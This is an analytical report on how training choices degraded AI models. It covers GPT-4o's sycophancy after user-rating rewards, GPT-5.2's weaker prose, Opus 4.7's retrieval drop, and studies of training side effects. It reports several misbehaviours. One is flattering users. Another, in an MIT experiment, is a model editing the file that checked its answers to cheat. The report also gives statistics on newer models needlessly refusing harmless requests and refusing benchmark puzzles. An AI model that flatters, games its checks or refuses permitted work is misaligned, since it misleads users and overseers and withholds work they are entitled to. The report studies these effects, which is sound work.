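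A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the numbers are invented. Let w be the weight of user ratings:

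total reward = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × user rating

A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 with users, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The primary signal still scores the candid answer higher in every row, but training favors the flattering one once w passes one third. If two changes each add 0.2 to the weight, training favors the flattering answer only when both are made. OpenAI's account follows this pattern. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

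### Why the checks before launch didn't stop it

OpenAI tested the update with offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model and the rest kept the old one. Users seemed to like the new model, but the test was hardly an independent check because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn.

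OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and the only warning came from some of them, who said that this one "felt" slightly off. The company chose to rely on the favorable numbers instead of their impression.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports, based on accounts from current and former employees, that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to flatter and to keep conversations going.

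Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had been told what the problem was and lacked only a measurement of it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so measuring it was possible.

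By Sunday, April 27, the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback to a version from late March called GG, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was also too flattering, but OpenAI accepted this to keep gains in mathematics, science and coding that it would have lost by going back further. Nothing suggests that the technical training had caused the flattery.

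### What a chat target can damage

GPT-4o shows that training for a non-agentic target can also make a model worse at something else. Training for approval made the model less honest, and OpenAI's explanation describes interference, because the new reward pushed directly against the signal that had favored candor. The only evidence so far for the exact cause is OpenAI's own analysis, which it called an early assessment. It has not published a comparison of two models that differ only in the user-rating reward. Llama 4 is weaker evidence of damage, but it shows how far a lab will customize a model for a chat leaderboard.

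So a lab that moved its effort from coding to chat ratings wouldn't necessarily get a better model overall. Chat ratings can fail to reward honesty, just as coding tests can fail to reward good prose. As in Holmström and Milgrom's example of the teacher, the result depends on which qualities the reward leaves out.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. It also said it would give more weight to its expert testers, even when A/B results looked good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. The new tests can catch another sycophantic model, but OpenAI still depends on its testers' impressions, and its willingness to act on them, to catch problems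 nobody has thought to measure.

The pressure to please users continued. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

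## GPT-5.2 and the decline in writing quality

Less than seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Sam Altman responded to complaints that its prose was hard to read by admitting that the company had got the model's writing wrong. He said most of the effort had gone into reasoning and coding. He didn't say how much worse the prose was, or whether training for code had damaged it directly. Other evidence on both questions is patchy.

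### From the launch to the town hall

OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days after Altman's "code red" memo. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) called it the company's most capable model series for professional work and emphasized spreadsheets, presentations, code, long documents and tool use. An appendix gave about 40 results in eight categories, none of them for writing. The announcement mentioned prose only in passing, saying that GPT-5.2 Instant, the version for quick answers, had improved at technical writing and translation and that early testers had noticed clearer explanations.

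Ten months earlier, OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.5 differently, saying that talking to it "feels more natural" and that it was useful for improving writing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. People who chose GPT-4.5 for its prose therefore had some reason to expect a later model to write at least as well.

Altman took questions from developers at a town hall on January 26, 2026, and OpenAI posted the recording on its developer forum as *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*. One question was about feedback that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman answered. He said that OpenAI had decided, for good reason, to put most of its effort into making GPT-5.2 "super good at intelligence, reasoning, coding, engineering". He added that the company had limited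 capacity and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another." He hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5, but gave no date.

In *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, Wilkins reports broader complaints from the data scientist Mehul Gupta, who described a "flatter tone", worse translation and inconsistent behavior across tasks. Gupta and OpenAI contradict each other on translation. OpenAI's announcement included no translation score, so its readers couldn't tell who was right.

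### An admission of neglect

Altman's answer is direct evidence of neglect. As head of the company, he knew how it had divided its effort, and he had little to gain from telling a room of customers that its newest model wrote badly. Search Engine Journal found it unusual for him to acknowledge a trade-off so openly. The launch announcement also shows the priorities he described.

The decline in GPT-5.2's writing is not evidence that training for code interferes with prose, because Altman said that OpenAI had also put less work into prose. That change alone would probably have made the writing worse. Training for code could have done some damage too, but Altman's remarks don't help to separate the two effects.

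Neglect is also the more convenient explanation for OpenAI. If bad prose comes from a temporary choice of priorities, the company can promise to fix it in the next release, as Altman did. But if the coding rewards themselves cause it, OpenAI's most important commercial goal conflicts with the quality of ChatGPT's answers. Altman evidently doesn't think they conflict, since he also said that models built mainly for coding should "write well, too," but he was stating an aim and offered no test of it.

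His answer supports only part of the claim about benchmarks. He said OpenAI had favored reasoning and coding but didn't say it had done so to win on a leaderboard. Businesses were paying for those skills in any case.

The comparison with GPT-4.5 is also hard to interpret because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 came out between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the prose may have got worse before OpenAI began work on GPT-5.2. If most of the decline came with GPT-5 in August 2025, the priorities that Altman described for GPT-5.2 explain why OpenAI didn't repair the prose, but not why it declined.

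### How much worse was the prose?

The best public test of AI writing, Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, can't show whether GPT-5.2 was a step down from earlier OpenAI models, because it doesn't include GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 is the oldest OpenAI model on the list, so the ratings can only show whether OpenAI's later models improved on it. The test ranks models by the votes of professional writers, including screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. They see two answers to the same request without knowing which models wrote them, and choose the better one. The requests range from bedtime stories and emails to landlords to verse in the style of the 1950s Beat poets. Surge AI collected more than 5,000 such comparisons for the first edition.

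They do show that GPT-5.2 was weak at writing by the standards of its time. In an April 2026 version of the list in Surge AI's *Leaderboards*, it came eleventh of twelve, over 100 points behind the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the same page, it came first of three models on a test of agents working in a simulated company. This is what one would expect if OpenAI had focused mainly on agents, although the agent test ran GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort and the writing test did not specify a reasoning effort.

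The judges found GPT-5.2 excellent at emails and marketing copy but said it struggled with more creative tasks. They found GPT-5.2 Chat, the version that gives quick answers in ChatGPT, solid for everyday writing. Their comments only partly match the complaint Altman heard, since a model with generally unreadable prose would be unlikely to write excellent emails.

Votes from the general public are less consistent. In October 2025, eight months after its release, GPT-4.5 was tied for first place in text on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* with a rating of 1441, though the votes covered every kind of request and a version of GPT-4o was only one point behind. After GPT-5.2 came out, Aigazine, an AI news site, reported that its high-reasoning version ranked 17th on the same leaderboard, while GPT-5.1's ranked 8th. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 ranked higher, in 14th place to GPT-5.1's 18th. Ranks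 can exaggerate small differences in rating, as they did with Llama 4. Still, if GPT-5.2 had been worse than its predecessor at everything, it should have ranked lower both with and without reasoning.

Automatic graders could test many old and new models cheaply, but they are poor at judging prose. EQ-Bench, a popular creative-writing leaderboard, uses an AI model to score stories. According to Surge AI's analysis, its judgments matched those of expert writers as little as 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. In one story about leaving home for college, the model in second place on EQ-Bench used four metaphors in the first five sentences. A human judge called the story "excessive to the point of parody", but the automatic grader scored it above a plainer rival and gave it especially high marks for originality and style. Readers can compare the two stories themselves, which matters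 because Surge sells expert-made training data and so profits if labs distrust automatic grading.

### A test of GPT-4o against its replacements

*When Better Means Less* (2026) measured a decline directly, but it did not test GPT-4.5, so its comparison differs from the one in the question to Altman. It compared chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI was about to withdraw, with the chat versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI recommended as replacements. The listed affiliations are an independent researcher and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

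The researchers collected 2,310 answers to 41 questions, nine longer conversations and 60 harmless requests designed to reveal needless refusals. Across the three models, the rate of needless refusals rose from 4.0% to 17.7% by automatic scoring, and from 15.2% to 42.8% when five AI judges applied a stricter standard. The share of answers that gave the user a full piece of original writing fell from 34.3% to 5.1%, and exclamation marks almost disappeared.

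The newer models were better at staying engaged and keeping track of context in longer conversations. Scores on benchmark questions did not differ significantly, and the researchers call the difference in the judges' quality ratings on those questions negligible.

The automatic refusal scores cover 527 answers, but these answer only 60 requests, about nine times each, so the results are less certain than they look. A model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, so nine answers to one request provide much less information than one answer to each of nine requests. A different set of 60 requests might have given quite different rates. The direction of the results is still plausible, because OpenAI listed excessive refusals in ChatGPT as a known issue when it launched GPT-5.2.

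The results for prose are harder to interpret. Using fewer exclamation marks is a change of style that many readers would welcome. A model that refuses or hedges also won't produce a full story, however well it can write, so the fall in original writing may partly be the rise in refusals counted a second time. *When Better Means Less* proposes that both happen because the newer models react to alarming words in a request instead of to its meaning. If that is right, the problem comes from safety training and has little to do with code. But the researchers inferred this from the models' answers and could not see how OpenAI trained them.

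### Factual accuracy improved

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 was more accurate than GPT-5.1. The company took real ChatGPT requests, removed identifying details, and used other AI models to look for mistakes in the answers.

| Share of answers with an error | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With web search | 8.8% | 6.1% | about 31% |
| Without web search | 12.7% | 12.0% | about 6% |

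The announcement advertised the larger improvement. Without search, the two models performed about equally well, so GPT-5.2 probably didn't know many more facts than GPT-5.1. It may have become better at finding and using them, which is an agentic skill. In that case, the same priorities that made GPT-5.2's writing worse also made it more accurate. However, OpenAI ran both models at maximum reasoning effort, and most people use ChatGPT with less.

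Retrieval from long documents improved far more. In one of OpenAI's tests, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one. In conversations of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 scored 77.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 29.6%. Gupta, by contrast, found that GPT-5.2 forgot earlier details of contracts and misread their cross-references. These findings could both be true, because the test measures whether a model can copy the right passage, while understanding a contract also requires working out how its passages affect one another.

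GPT-5.2 improved in both accuracy and retrieval, which makes a general decline unlikely. If agentic competition made models worse at everything else, we would expect both to have fallen.

### Later GPT-5 models

OpenAI's later models wrote better, though the improvement was not immediate. The ratings below, with 95% confidence intervals, come from the two editions of Surge AI's list.

| Model | April 2026 | August 2026 | Range in August |
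|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 990 | 955 | 930–980 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 1029 | 991 | 975–1007 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1022 | 980 | 964–997 |
| GPT-5.5 | not listed | 1038 | 1020–1055 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not listed | 1061 | 1040–1082 |

GPT-5.2 lost points between April and August because stronger rivals had joined the list, not because it got worse. Every other model that appears in both editions also lost points. In August, GPT-5.4 scored 25 points higher than GPT-5.2, but their ranges overlap, so GPT-5.4 may have been no better. GPT-5.5 was clearly better than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 106 points higher than GPT-5.2, so the judges should prefer its writing about 65% of the time.

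ChatGPT's quick-answer model may have recovered sooner. Aigazine reported that an updated GPT-5.2 chat model scored 1478 on Arena's text leaderboard, 40 points higher than the earlier version. That score was based on only about 2,300 votes, which covered all kinds of conversation.

GPT-4.5 isn't on Surge's list, so it is unclear from these ratings whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise to surpass it. The ratings are evidence against Jared Friedman's view, in the Y Combinator statement, that the next release won't fix the problem. OpenAI turned further toward coding in March 2026, but by July it had a model that wrote much better than GPT-5.2.

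Anthropic's models also suggest that a lab can do well at both agentic tasks and writing. Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on the partly agentic Artificial Analysis index in September. Claude Fable 5 led Surge's writing list, and on November 22 Arena (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for creative writing, four points ahead of the next model. Outsiders see only the finished models, so they can't rule out that training for code hurt the writing and that Anthropic spent extra effort to make up for it.

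### What a pure test of correctness does to style

Friedman's stronger claim is that the rewards for code themselves flatten voice and style. *Right in the Right Way* comes closer to testing this than any product release does. Four MIT researchers trained small models on three tasks, and for each task they compared ordinary training on a reward with training that also used demonstrations, which are examples of good answers.

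In the first task, models repaired faulty programs from programming competitions. The researchers had 22,000 training examples, each with a set of tests and a repair by a human programmer. They measured whether the repaired program passed its tests and how many tokens the model had inserted or deleted. People usually prefer a small repair, because they can check it quickly and still recognize their own program afterwards. When the tests alone determined the reward, the model learned to rewrite everything from scratch, even though the prompt told it not to.

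To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human repairs from the first model's repairs. They then changed the reward:

reward = (1 if the program passes its tests, otherwise 0) × (probability, according to the discriminator, that a human wrote the repair)

Suppose that a small repair and a complete rewrite both pass the tests, and the discriminator gives the repair a 0.8 probability of being human-written and the rewrite 0.1. Those probabilities are their rewards, so training favors the small repair. A repair that looks human but fails its tests earns nothing. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so it can learn to recognize new habits of the model that human programmers don't share. With this reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone, and the repairs were about as small as the human ones.

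Multiplying the two parts of the reward matters most when the tests are easy to cheat. In another task, the model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, but it could edit the file that checked its answer. After ordinary training, it cheated more than 96% of the time. If the researchers had added the two parts, a cheating answer would still have earned a full point for passing. With multiplication, the reward for a cheating answer fell toward zero once the discriminator classified it as typical of the model. Cheating dropped to about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The demonstrations for this task came from an OpenAI model, and a tenth of them contained cheating.

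The remaining task was writing stories. The researchers used 25,000 prompts from Reddit, each with a popular story by a human writer. During training, an AI judge compared the model's story with the human one and rewarded the model if it preferred the model's story. A stronger judge, GPT-5.5, made the final comparisons and also sorted 200 stories by 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing.

| | Ordinary training | Training with demonstrations |
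|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs | Similar accuracy, but wholesale rewrites | 65% repaired, with small edits |
| Number puzzles | Cheated over 96% of the time | 60% solved, about 1% cheating |
| Stories | Slightly more wins against human stories, with much less variety | 22% wins against human stories, with a range of styles closer to human writers' |

The stories from ordinary training had become very similar. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories. Around 30% were overwritten, while almost none of the stories from the other methods were. This resembles what Surge found on EQ-Bench, where an automatic grader rewarded large numbers of metaphors. A model trained on an AI judge's scores will learn to write ornate prose if the judge rewards it.

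That result supports a narrower conclusion than Friedman's. The reward for the stories was an AI judge's opinion, not a verifiable reward, so the experiment shows that training toward one judge's taste can make stories more uniform. The repair task did use a verifiable reward, and it changed the style of the code. Neither experiment tested how training on code affects a model's prose, which is the subject of Friedman's claim.

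### A model trained on database queries

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to write queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The model could run its queries with a tool. They then tested it on a similar set of queries called Bird, a less similar set called Spider, and mathematics, for which it had received no extra training.

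They measured variety by giving models repeated attempts at each problem. For example, one model might have a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. It solves about five on the first attempt, but with eight attempts at each problem, its chance of solving a given one rises to 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. A second model might always solve the same six problems and never the other four. It does better on the first attempt, but further attempts don't help it. Training that turns the first model into the second raises the usual first-attempt score while narrowing what the model can do.

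This is largely what happened with SQL. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. For mathematics, this is the average over six tests, in which the model had 8 to 64 attempts at each problem.

| | Before training | No penalty | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, one attempt | 42.4 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Bird, 16 attempts | 75.0 | 67.7 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
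| Spider, one attempt | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 77.4 |
| Spider, 16 attempts | 93.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics, many attempts | 60.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 | 61.0 |

Without a penalty, the model's single-attempt score on Bird rose by 16 points, but it solved fewer problems than before when given 16 attempts. Its mathematics score also fell by eight points, although it had trained only on SQL. Training on a coding task had interfered with mathematics, though many people would expect the two to help each other.

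The penalties are ways of keeping a model close to its earlier self during training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. It depends on the order in which one compares them:

reverse KL = sum of new × log(new ÷ old)

forward KL = sum of old × log(old ÷ new)

Here "old" and "new" are the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer before and after training. Suppose that it originally solved a problem in two styles, each half of the time, and that training makes the second style rarer:

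| Share of the second style after training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

In this example the reverse penalty can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, even if the second style disappears completely, so a large enough reward for the first style will outweigh it. The forward penalty grows without limit as the second style disappears, so the model has to keep some of both. In practice, Li and colleagues found that a model trained with the reverse penalty ended up producing one style of solution, while one trained with the forward penalty kept several. Developers normally use the reverse KL penalty.

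Their forward-KL method also differs from ordinary training in that it divides up the training problems. The starting model attempted each problem eight times. The researchers set aside most of the problems that it solved at least six times, and used them only to rehearse its earlier correct answers. They applied the reward, without a penalty, to the harder problems. Part of the benefit could therefore have come from this division, but the penalty evidently mattered too. In a variant with a related, symmetrical penalty, the researchers kept the division the same and raised the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.2. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 68.1% to 72.4% on Bird and from 80.8% to 84.1% on Spider.

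### How far these results apply to GPT-5.2

Most of these experiments trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on a single narrow task. OpenAI trains much larger models on many tasks together, and practicing a skill can keep it from declining while the model trains on other tasks. Li and colleagues note that their SQL training included no general-purpose data. The effect also varied between models. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a model specialized for mathematics, on mathematics problems, its average score over many attempts rose from 65.4% to 67.7% even with ordinary training, though it fell on the hardest competition problems.

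Repeated attempts also measure what readers complain about indirectly. A person who asks for one email can get an excellent one even if the model would write nearly the same email every time. Lost variety becomes noticeable when someone reads many answers, or when millions of people publish text from the same model. GPT-5.2's critics called its prose unwieldy and hard to read, which is a different problem from a lack of variety.

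Both remedies kept the reward for correct answers. With the forward-KL penalty, the model improved at SQL as much as it did with the usual methods and kept its mathematical ability. With the discriminator, the model repaired about as many programs as before without rewriting them. These results suggest that rewarding correct code does not inevitably damage other abilities. The damage seems to depend on how developers train the model, so they can avoid at least some of it.

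### Training a model to write

A lab that wants better prose has to decide what to reward. With the discriminator in *Right in the Right Way*, the lab doesn't have to define good writing, because human examples serve as the standard. But training was unstable when the discriminator read whole stories. It relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down in response. Training became steadier when the researchers gave the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. The summaries then determine which qualities the model learns, so a quality they omit may not improve.

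After fine-tuning on the human stories alone, the model imitated their surface, but its stories lost coherence, got stuck in loops, and won even fewer comparisons than before. Adding a reward, with the reverse-KL penalty to keep the model close to the fine-tuned version, didn't work well either. The model gained little from the reward when the penalty was strong and drifted away from human style when it was weak. The researchers attribute this to the penalty working on one token at a time, whereas style depends on the whole text, and an ominous story can use mostly the same words as a cheerful one.

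Another approach is to write down what good prose requires. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, researchers led by Meta's AI laboratory used reinforcement learning with rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, that they aligned with the judgments of human experts. Rubrics can require a text to be concise or to answer the reader's question, but they are less suited to originality. Surge AI points out that a poem can have eight lines, be about the moon and still be forgettable. Rewards for prose can also make a model worse in other ways. In the HARPO experiment, creative writing improved, but the model made many more unsupported statements.

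All these methods need staff to produce good examples, expert judgments or careful experiments. Neglect and interference are therefore connected. A lab can probably limit the damage that coding rewards do to style, but only if it assigns people to the problem. A lab as short of bandwidth as Altman said OpenAI was may leave that work for a later release.

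## Claude Opus 4.7 and the drop in long-document retrieval

Anthropic measured a large drop in Claude Opus 4.7's ability to find passages in long texts, but has not said what caused it. OpenAI, by contrast, admitted why GPT-5.2 wrote badly, but few people had measured how much worse its writing was.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, about two months after Opus 4.6. In its launch announcement, Anthropic emphasized software engineering and called the new model "a direct upgrade" to the old one. The scores in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) are more mixed:

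| Test | What the model does | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes software bugs | 80.8% | 87.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Makes larger software changes | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| OfficeQA Pro | Answers questions about long office documents | 57.1% | 80.6% |
| BrowseComp | Finds obscure facts on the web | 83.7% | 79.3% |
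| DeepSearchQA | Compiles complete lists from the web | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| MRCR v2, up to 256,000 tokens | Finds one of eight similar passages | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| MRCR v2, up to a million tokens | Finds one of eight similar passages | 78.3% | 32.2% |

The system card's summary table doesn't include MRCR. Anthropic reported those scores later in the card, in the section on long texts, and noted there that Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6.

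The declines in web search are much smaller, and the one on DeepSearchQA probably didn't reflect a loss of ability. In these tests a model can gather more text than it can handle at once, so it periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 do this whenever it reached 50,000 tokens, and Opus 4.7 at 200,000. When Anthropic reran DeepSearchQA for its *System Card* (2026) on Opus 4.8, the next model, it used no summaries and gave every model a budget of a million tokens. Opus 4.6 scored 88.7% and Opus 4.7 89.4%.

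On BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.7 at all three token limits Anthropic tried, and the company advised users to test both models on their own searches. The summary settings differed there too, so it is unclear how much of the 4.4-point gap comes from the models themselves.

### How MRCR works

MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, is the OpenAI test on which GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5.1. Suppose a user asks a model for a poem about rivers, then a story about rivers, a poem about mountains and two more poems about rivers. The user then asks for a copy of the second poem about rivers. The right answer is the fourth text the model wrote. A model that looks only for texts about rivers will find four candidates, and a model that finds the three river poems can still return the wrong one if it miscounts.

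Anthropic used the hardest form of the test, with eight matching texts, or "needles". The shorter conversations have 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, and the longer ones have 524,000 to 1,024,000.

A program scores each answer by how closely it matches the right text. The published percentage is the average of these scores, so it is not exactly the share of questions the model got right. A model that recognized all eight texts but picked one at random would score 12.5%, plus partial credit for wrong texts that resembled the right one.

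The drop is too large to be chance. Opus 4.7 lost 33 points on the shorter conversations and 46 on the longer ones, and even with only 100 questions at each length, the standard error of each score would be at most five points. But Opus 4.6 had been exceptionally good at this test. On the longer conversations, Opus 4.7 fell to about the level of its rivals, GPT-5.4 (36.6%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (25.9%). On the shorter ones, it tied with Gemini, 20 points behind GPT-5.4.

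### How GraphWalks differs

GraphWalks, another long-text test from OpenAI, fills the prompt with one-way links between points that have meaningless names made of digits and letters. In a tiny example, A links to B and C, B and C both link to D, and D links to E.

For some questions, the model must list a point's parents, which are all the points that link to it. The parents of D are B and C. For others, it must do a breadth-first search, listing every point exactly a given number of steps from the start. D is two steps from A, and E is three. The search is harder because the model has to find the links from A before it can look for the next names. Unlike MRCR, GraphWalks doesn't require a model to tell near-copies apart, remember their order or reproduce a long passage.

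The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the listed points that are right) with recall (the share of the right points that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the correct answer has four points and the model lists five, three of them correct, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67.

The table below gives results for three Opus models, all at the highest effort setting. Its MRCR scores for Opus 4.6 differ slightly from the ones above because those come from another setting.

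| Test | Length | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 256,000 tokens | 93.0 | 59.2 | not reported |
| MRCR | 1 million tokens | 76.0 | 32.2 | not reported |
| GraphWalks, parents | 256,000 tokens | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| GraphWalks, parents | 1 million tokens | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 |
| GraphWalks, search | 256,000 tokens | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 |
| GraphWalks, search | 1 million tokens | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 |

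Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on three of the four GraphWalks tests and lost by less than two points on the other, so it evidently did not get worse at handling long texts in general. It got worse at distinguishing similar passages, keeping track of their order, or copying the right one, but the MRCR scores don't show which.

The OfficeQA Pro results also suggest that the decline was narrow. The benchmark's questions require models to extract information precisely from long professional documents, and Opus 4.7 gained more than 23 points on it. Some of that gain may come from better vision. Opus 4.7 accepts images with over three times as many pixels as Opus 4.6, which would help if the documents include scans or charts.

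Some users noticed improvements as well. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* quotes a programmer who found that the model stayed on track at 400,000 to 500,000 tokens, and a writer who said it was the first model to consistently understand an unpublished story full of characters lying to one another. The story was 160 kilobytes, probably around 40,000 tokens, so it was much shorter than the MRCR conversations.

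### The reasoning budget

Anthropic's main comparison on MRCR used different settings for the two models. Opus 4.6 had a fixed budget of 64,000 reasoning tokens. Opus 4.7 offers only "adaptive thinking", in which the model determines how much to reason, guided by an effort setting. Mowshowitz believed that Opus 4.6 scored high because it used a very large budget. If so, the change in settings would explain the drop.

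Losing the fixed thinking budget can't explain the drop, though the idea is plausible because a model with room to reason could list all eight matching passages and count them before answering. Opus 4.6 scored about the same with and without the fixed budget. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Opus 4.6, the model scored 91.9% on the shorter conversations and 78.3% on the longer ones with the fixed budget. With adaptive thinking at maximum effort, the setting Anthropic later used for Opus 4.7, it scored 93.0% and 76.0%.

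Opus 4.7 could still have reasoned less than Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, because that setting does not guarantee a particular amount of reasoning. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, gave Opus 4.7 an unpublished text of hers and asked who wrote it. It was right five times out of five with maximum reasoning but less reliable in the chat product, and she suspected that adaptive thinking was sometimes the reason.

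Anthropic has not published how many tokens either model spent on reasoning in MRCR. If Opus 4.7 did reason too little, its training is a more likely cause than the effort setting, since training shaped its decisions about when to reason and the effort was already at its maximum. A tester could check whether it reasoned too little by telling it to list every matching passage before it answers. If its score rose to around 90%, the model could still find the passages but had not been reasoning enough to do so.

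Opus 4.7 also divides text into tokens differently, so the same text can take up to 35% more tokens. A conversation that is 256,000 tokens long for Opus 4.6 would be at most about 346,000 tokens long for Opus 4.7. The extra length can't explain much of the drop either, because Opus 4.6 still scored 76% on conversations of more than 500,000 tokens.

### Did Anthropic give up retrieval for code?

Opus 4.7 gained 11 points on SWE-bench Pro and lost up to 46 on MRCR, but Anthropic has published nothing that connects the gain to the loss. Besides the post-training, Anthropic changed how the model divides text into tokens and moved the end of its training data from May 2025 to January 2026. Either change, or one that Anthropic hasn't disclosed, could have affected retrieval.

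Opus 4.8 is evidence that a model can get better at coding without getting worse with long texts. It scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 64.3%, and improved on all four GraphWalks tests. Coding could still conflict with the narrower skill that MRCR measures, but the system cards have no MRCR score for Opus 4.8 to check this.

If there was a trade-off, it seems more likely that Anthropic neglected long-document retrieval than that agentic training interfered with it. Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and smaller Anthropic model, scored only 10.8% on the shorter MRCR conversations. Opus 4.6 scored 91.9%, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic trained it on tasks of this kind. If the company then left those tasks out of Opus 4.7's training, the score would fall back toward those of rival models, as it did.

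A post on X by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, also fits this kind of neglect. He wrote after the release that Anthropic cared more about "applied long-context capability than needle-retrieval", and that Opus 4.7 did very well on code with long contexts in internal use. But he was explaining why Anthropic preferred one test to another. He didn't say that Anthropic had changed the training, or mention any aim of winning on SWE-bench.

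### Is MRCR a poor test?

Cherny mainly argued that the MRCR result didn't matter much. He wrote that the test was "built around stacking distractors to trick the model", that people don't use long contexts this way, and that GraphWalks was a better guide to practical reasoning. He said Anthropic had been phasing out MRCR but had kept it in the Opus 4.7 system card "for scientific honesty".

He is right that few people need the fourth of eight poems on the same subject. But real documents often contain near-copies, such as successive drafts of a contract, quarterly reports with identical headings, or versions of a function that an agent rewrote several times in a coding session. A lawyer who asks what the second draft said about termination needs the skill that MRCR tests. GraphWalks, which fills a prompt with links between meaningless names, hardly resembles ordinary use.

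MRCR can show that a model has changed even if it is a poor guide to usefulness. Opus 4.7 did far worse on it than Opus 4.6 at the same effort setting. That loss is real, though Cherny's objection is a reason to think that few users would notice it.

Another possibility is that Opus 4.7 could do the task but tends not to comply with artificial tests. Lech Mazur, an independent tester whose results Mowshowitz quotes, found that it refused more than half of the word puzzles in one benchmark. It was also slightly less accurate than Opus 4.6 on the puzzles it did answer (90.9% against 94.7%). A general tendency of this kind doesn't explain the MRCR result well, though, because Opus 4.7 improved on GraphWalks, which is at least as artificial.

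### Dropping a test after a bad score

Anthropic's criticism of MRCR would be more convincing if the company had made it while its models were scoring well on it. In February 2026, Anthropic used the test to present Opus 4.6 as state of the art in "long context comprehension and precise sequential reasoning". Two months later, after the score had fallen sharply, Cherny said the test didn't reflect how people use long contexts.

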